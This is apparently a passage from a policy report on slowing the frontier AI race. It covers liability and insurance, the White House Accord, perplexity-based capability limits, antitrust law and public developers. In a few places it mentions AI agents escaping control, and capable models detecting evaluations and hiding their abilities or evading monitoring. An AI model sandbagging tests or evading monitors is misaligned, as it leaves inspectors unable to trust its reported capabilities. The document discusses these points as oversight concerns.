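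The objection to liability is that companies would pay for all the harm their models do but collect only part of the benefit, so they might hold back useful products. California's legislature dropped liability provisions from SB 53 after the industry lobbied against the bill (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*).

### Harm that no company could pay for

Neither rule works properly for a catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than it has. If courts awarded $10 million for each death (an invented figure), damages for an attack that killed a million people would total $10 trillion, about seven times Anthropic's value at its offer price.

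Suppose a company worth $1 trillion faces a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. Society's expected loss is $10 billion a year, but the company's is only $1 billion, because it can lose no more than it is worth. A safeguard that removes the danger and costs $5 billion a year would be worth buying for society, but the company would lose money by buying it.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed making companies pay in advance, through extra damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. Suppose the company in the example has a 10% chance each year of a near miss, such as an AI agent that escapes control and does minor damage. If it had to pay $90 billion for each near miss, its expected losses would rise by $9 billion a year, to $10 billion. It would then buy the safeguard, if the safeguard also prevented near misses.

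Weil's proposal would cover cases like the break-in at Hugging Face, because the damage was small compared with what a more capable agent might do. But American courts could hardly impose such a charge today, because the Supreme Court has said punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation for actual harm. A break-in that did $10 million of damage might then support a penalty of about $90 million, a thousandth of what the example requires. A legislature would probably have to create the charge.

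It would also need to set the size of the charge, which is hard because nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe well. If the yearly chance were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the right charge would be $9 billion. A large charge would also tempt companies to hide near misses, so hiding one would have to cost much more than reporting it.

### Suits over chatbots

Current lawsuits mostly concern a different type of harm. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and several private plaintiffs filed 13 complaints against OpenAI on October 13 and 14, 2026. Florida had sued in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising its products as safe when they were harmful, especially to children. Their examples include encouraging violence and suicide, and giving dangerous medical advice.

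Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several families and users, accuses OpenAI of negligence in the death of a 15-year-old. In another case, Bowen Wan's parents say ChatGPT helped her stop taking epilepsy medication before she died. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim.

Companies changed their products after earlier lawsuits. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. A year later the company announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and other families. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the parents of 16-year-old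 Adam Raine sued it over his death.

Character.AI's change is better evidence than a new policy document, because the company gave up a product that some of its users liked best. But the companies faced other pressures besides lawsuits. Federal regulators had opened an inquiry into chatbots and children, lawmakers were drafting rules, and the stories had badly damaged the companies' reputations.

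These victims were also users, or users' children, and their families could point to the conversations. The victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease might never learn which model had helped the attacker. One of the October suits concerns something closer to the dangers that frontier leaders describe. Iowa brought a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, and the states cite OpenAI's statements about the Hugging Face break-in.

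### Compulsory insurance

If the law required frontier AI companies to insure against catastrophes, each would pay a yearly premium before anyone got hurt, and a safer company could pay less. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a December 2025 study by Cristian Trout, estimates from conversations with insurers that premiums might be 6 to 10% of the maximum payout, and that few insurers would offer more than about $500 million of coverage.

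If insurers did offer $2 billion of coverage at an annual premium of 10%, a company would pay $200 million a year. Persuading its insurer to halve that premium would save it $100 million a year, a hundred times New York's fine for a first violation.

Insurance can also make companies more careless, because someone else pays for their accidents. It improves safety only if the insurer does enough to offset this. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on the findings. The insurers with the best records in preventing accidents are mostly mutuals, which their customers own, or specialists in one industry.

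Ordinary competition between insurers works less well. An insurer that wants a larger share of a new market may charge too little and wait to see what goes wrong. It also has little reason to pay for safety research if its customers can take the results to a cheaper rival. Under a negligence rule, an insurer can save money by helping customers avoid liability, even if this prevents no accidents.

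Trout concludes that the race for market share may distort frontier AI companies' decisions more than their inability to pay for disasters, which Trout had expected to be the main problem. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, roughly the most insurance coverage any company can buy.

The study therefore recommends compulsory insurance only for the few companies at the frontier, with at least about $2 billion of coverage for catastrophes. Insurers would have to cover dangers they normally exclude, such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Companies couldn't use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would do little to restrain its owner. Trout hopes the companies would form a mutual, share safety research and monitor each other. If they refused,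 the government could force insurers to cover them jointly, at a higher price.

Trout works for a company that insures AI, although the company didn't pay for the study. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can tell which AI companies are safer, because insurers have struggled to tell which companies have better cybersecurity. Trout replies that even a crude premium based on the size of a company's operations would discourage the company from expanding too fast. But $200 million a year is about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, so the price alone would hardly slow Anthropic down.

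An insurer's power to refuse coverage would matter more. If a company couldn't legally operate without insurance, the insurer could demand better safeguards before renewing the policy, much as some insurers now require stronger login security before covering a business against hacking. A mutual insurer, which is owned by the companies it covers, could then stop one of its owners from operating, and the other owners would be that company's competitors.

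## Would joint limits, fewer firms or public ownership slow the race?

Fines, lawsuits and insurance make it more expensive for a company to cause harm, but they do little to reduce what it gains by getting ahead of its rivals. A company that expects to avoid accidents can therefore go as fast as before. To slow the race, the companies could agree on a limit, or governments could either change the number of competing companies or build frontier AI themselves.

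### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for four layers of control at each company. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. An internal team makes sure the monitoring works, an independent outsider audits it, and an independent board committee oversees the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

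The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It has no penalties and no limit on speed, and companies don't have to publish their audits. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

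Gan applied the model of three racing labs to the accord and found that it would not slow the labs down. Better controls don't reduce the value of a month's lead, and each lab can still choose how much computing power to spend on capability research. A lab that waits alone still lowers its odds of winning the commercial prize.

Audits could still make the race safer by making labs put more effort into safety. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety research from 5% to 25% cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, or to 4% if a common rule also set the pace. Without that rule, part of the benefit disappeared because the labs sped up. Once safety work has removed some of the danger, waiting another month removes less, so labs are less willing to wait. The labs in the model also stop serving customers to free up computing power, which real companies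 could hardly afford to do, so less of the benefit may be lost in practice.

A drop of 21 points is slightly more than the 18 points Gan found when one lab almost stopped its capability research and the others carried on. This is a good argument for the accord as a first step, except that the accord doesn't require anyone to spend more on safety. If audits only made existing safety research 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 66%.

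The accord could also make it easier to introduce a limit on speed later. Any such limit would need outside evaluators in every company, and Meta and xAI signed the accord despite their poor safety grades. If the companies allowed it, those evaluators could also warn them early when a rival speeds up. Pacing depends on this early warning in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", and Basu says the accord makes self-regulation Washington's official answer to a series of safety failures. If Congress agrees with Sacks, the accord could delay stricter rules.

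### A limit on capability

Two months later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman asked AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

They want shared limits so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and they say OpenAI's own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Until somebody settles those questions, a company can support the idea without giving anything up.

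A mild limit might not achieve much. In Gan's model, if every lab halves its capability research from 50% to 25% of its computing power, the takeoff lasts 22 months instead of 18. The delay is short because the labs keep adding chips and because doubling the chips used for research doesn't double its speed. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%. The best rule that delays the takeoff by no more than a year lowers it to 47%, and the best rule overall lowers it to 6% but delays the takeoff by more than four years.

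Any limit also needs a measure of capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed one on November 22. Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a long time, according to a German report, KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026).

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it hasn't seen. If the model always gives the correct token a probability of one in four, it is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options, and its perplexity is 4. If it gives the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2. In general,

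perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures. The last column is a calculation from them.

| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
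| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

Perplexity has a clear advantage over the amount of computing power used in training, which California's and New York's laws measure with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Perplexity falls when a company finds a better training method, so it can reveal progress that didn't need more chips. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to a Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A limit on computing power alone could therefore miss some of the most capable models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,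 considers perplexity a good candidate to be one of several measures.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but described three drawbacks of a limit based on perplexity. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarizes these drawbacks.

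Perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability and GPT-4o scores 127. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Companies could also cheat easily. Kaplan thinks they could change how they train a model so that its loss gets worse but its abilities don't, with almost no downside. By OpenAI's figures, the loss of the model that produced new mathematics is only 0.06 away from the range where OpenAI expects the next transformative abilities, so a small distortion in reported loss could hide a large advance.

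Kaplan's last concern is that a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic uses thousands of different tasks in its reinforcement learning, and has evidence that faulty tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

These are strong objections to using perplexity alone, but Pachocki had suggested combining it with other measurements. Kaplan would add a model's overall ability once all its training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The two companies therefore disagree more about what to measure than about whether to have limits.

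### What inspectors would have to check

Inspectors would need access to models that companies haven't released, because a check at the time of release would miss them. Kaplan's charts include three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scored well above the best one Anthropic sells.

They would also need a common test, because perplexity scores on different texts aren't comparable. OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal source code, which it is unlikely to give to competitors. Companies also divide text into tokens in different ways, so a shared score would have to measure uncertainty per character instead of per token.

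Under a limit, companies would want their models to look worse on tests, the opposite of their usual incentive. If a model's score seemed suspiciously low, inspectors could give it a little extra training to see whether the score quickly improves, but they would need access to the model's weights. A capable model might also detect that it is being tested and hide its abilities. Kaplan's proposal to measure how well models evade monitoring is therefore important, because inspectors can't rely on their other measurements of a model that can fool them.

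A limit on research, like the one in Gan's model, would require inspectors to know how companies use their chips. The same chips can serve customers, test safeguards or train a stronger model, so a company could label its research as another use. Gan's strictest rule limits capability research to 0.06% of computing power, or 600 chips in a million. A company that secretly used another 600 would double its research computing, and inspectors would have to find those chips among the other 999,400.

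The waiting period that Amodei wants between finishing a model and using it to improve later ones looks easier to check. Inspectors would need to know when training ended and what staff then used the model for. They would still have to decide whether using the model to fix the company's ordinary software counts as improving later models.

### Competition law

Companies that agree to develop AI more slowly may be breaking the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, courts usually treat the agreement as illegal without considering its benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

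Companies probably couldn't defend an agreement to slow down by arguing that competition is dangerous. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The court rejected this defense, reasoning that exceptions for dangerous products would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. The argument that market incentives explain AI companies' conduct is similar, so it may not help them in court even if it is correct.

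European regulators have punished companies for jointly holding back a technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. The carmakers' agreement let them avoid making cleaner cars, while an agreement among AI companies to slow down would be meant to protect the public. But a regulator would have to take the companies' word for that purpose unless someone could check what they were doing with the extra time.

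Much cooperation on safety is probably lawful. Companies can share alignment research, warn each other about security flaws and develop common tests, as long as they don't discuss prices or launch dates and each decides for itself what to release. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting. But the statute behind that guidance doesn't generally protect a venture that restricts its members' separate research, as a pacing agreement would. Gan also cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that even the White House accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

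Each company could instead adopt the same limit on its own, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal. Independent decisions are lawful even when they match, but a court can infer a secret agreement from meetings and public signals. The companies can also lobby together for a law that limits all of them, because American law protects joint appeals to the government.

If the companies wanted to set the limits themselves, they would need an exemption from Congress. A promise from the Justice Department not to sue wouldn't be enough, because customers could still sue for three times their losses. The Defense Production Act is a possible model. It lets the government sponsor agreements between competitors and gives those who follow them a defense against antitrust claims. The attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive arrangement wouldn't work, officials supervise the meetings,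 and the agreements expire. The government used the act during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies.

An exemption for AI would need similar protections. It should cover safety thresholds and the pace of development but leave companies competing over prices, customers and staff. New companies should be able to join on the same terms, or the leaders could use the agreement to keep them out. The agreement would also need penalties, since in Gan's model each lab would gain by breaking a voluntary promise to slow down. Gan thinks it makes sense to treat agreements on pacing differently from agreements on prices or output, but the model doesn't include prices, so it can't show that an exemption would be harmless to customers.

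### Fewer companies or more?

Critics of concentrated power, such as Schneier and Sanders, want antitrust law enforced more strictly, but models of the race suggest that stricter enforcement could be dangerous if it puts more companies at the frontier.

In Gan's model, two labs are less dangerous than three because each of the two spends only 11% of its computing power on capability research, which lengthens the takeoff to 28 months. A single lab would have no rival to beat and would bear alone the losses from a catastrophe that several labs would otherwise share, so it would move as slowly as three labs under a common rule.

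These figures apply when a lab closes and its computing power is lost. After a merger, the combined company would probably keep both sets of chips and could develop faster than either lab did before. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues come closer to modeling a merger because they divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms. They also find less risk with fewer firms.

Their results on resources imply that capping each firm's chips would always delay AGI, but would make it safer only if there are many firms and more dangerous if there are few. The effect on safety reverses at the number of firms where AGI stops being worth building even for the firms.

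Suppose (with invented numbers) that a firm spends 6 units on speed and 4 on safety, and a cap on chips then reduces its budget to 8. If it cuts speed to 5.5 and safety to 2.5, AGI will arrive later but with much less safety work behind it. Nobody knows whether a cap would make today's market safer or more dangerous. A government that capped chips could reduce the danger by also setting a minimum for safety research, although companies might relabel other work to meet it.

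Neither model includes the political power or pricing power a company would have if it alone controlled the most capable AI. A single company would have no rivals to expose its mistakes or offer its worried researchers another job. A government that allowed a monopoly for the sake of safety would rely heavily on the people running that company.

The two goals don't always conflict. For example, regulators could stop a cloud company from favoring an AI developer it owns shares in without adding another company to the race. A common rule would also make the number of companies matter less. In Gan's main version of the model, three labs under such a rule are no more dangerous than two, because none can get ahead by hurrying. If each new lab brings its own danger, more labs would still mean more risk, but they wouldn't push each other to go faster. Breaking up frontier companies would therefore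 be safer after a common rule is in place than before.

### Publishing everything

Secrecy helps a company keep its lead, so Gan also asks what would happen if every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable. Gan finds that the labs would slow down as much as they would under a common rule.

Publication removes both of the model's reasons to hurry. No lab can get ahead, because its rivals learn of each discovery at the same moment. The labs also share one frontier, so extra research by one of three labs moves it a third as far as the same increase by all three would. This brings the end of the takeoff forward by a third as much and adds a third as much danger. The lab therefore weighs the full danger of each month saved against the full benefit, as the industry would if the labs decided together.

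Gan calls this an ideal. Labs that publish late get a head start in the meantime, and keeping some research private gives them a reason to hurry again. The model also leaves out the possibility that foreign rivals could read whatever labs publish. It doesn't cover criminals either, since the only danger it includes is losing control of AI.

Today's open-weight models don't meet Gan's conditions. A company that releases a model's weights may still keep its training methods and next model secret. DeepSeek gave its models away and still moved fast. Companies also have strong reasons to keep their discoveries secret, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence about its research. A government would probably have to force companies to publish and then check for secret research, so a publication rule would be no easier to enforce than a limit on speed.

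### A public developer

A public developer wouldn't need to please investors or win customers, so it could move more slowly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think a public developer can sometimes help. Whether it would depends largely on whether it replaces private companies or operates alongside them.

A public lab that competes alongside private labs may be too slow to matter. Suppose one joined Gan's race against three private labs that kept their current pace. If it followed the common-rule pace, it would finish more than four years after them and, by Gan's formula, have less than a 1% chance of winning the prize. If it spent 10% of its computing power on capability research, it would finish about ten months behind and have roughly a 13% chance. It would have to go as fast as the private labs to compete on equal terms. A slower public lab could still do useful safety research and train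 experts who could inspect the private companies.

Switzerland's Apertus is an example of public development. Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, and published its weights, training data and methods. They trained the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, after removing material from websites that had opted out of AI training. That took about 6 × 10^24 operations by a common rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), or roughly a sixteenth of the threshold in California's law.

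The Swiss model Apertus shows that a public body can build a useful model far more openly than the leading companies do, but its developers never had a lead to protect. Building a frontier model would cost far more. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power are several times the Swiss federal government's annual budget, so only a large country or a group of countries could pay for a comparable project.

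A large country would have its own reasons to hurry. The Manhattan Project had no investors to satisfy. The United States started it partly because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany was not close to completing one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but almost everyone else kept working on it.

National projects would reduce the number of competitors but might make them more hostile to each other, which could cancel most of the safety benefit. In an example from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, five moderately hostile teams had a 60% chance of disaster, and two fully hostile teams had a 50% chance.

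A government may also be less cautious than the companies it replaces. The Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a state that owned the developer could have removed them itself. It would also be responsible for inspecting its own project, probably in secret.

Rival states could avoid some of these problems by building frontier AI together, as European countries did with particle physics at CERN. None would then need to beat the others. But each would want proof that its partners weren't running secret projects at home, which would require the same inspections as a treaty to slow AI development.
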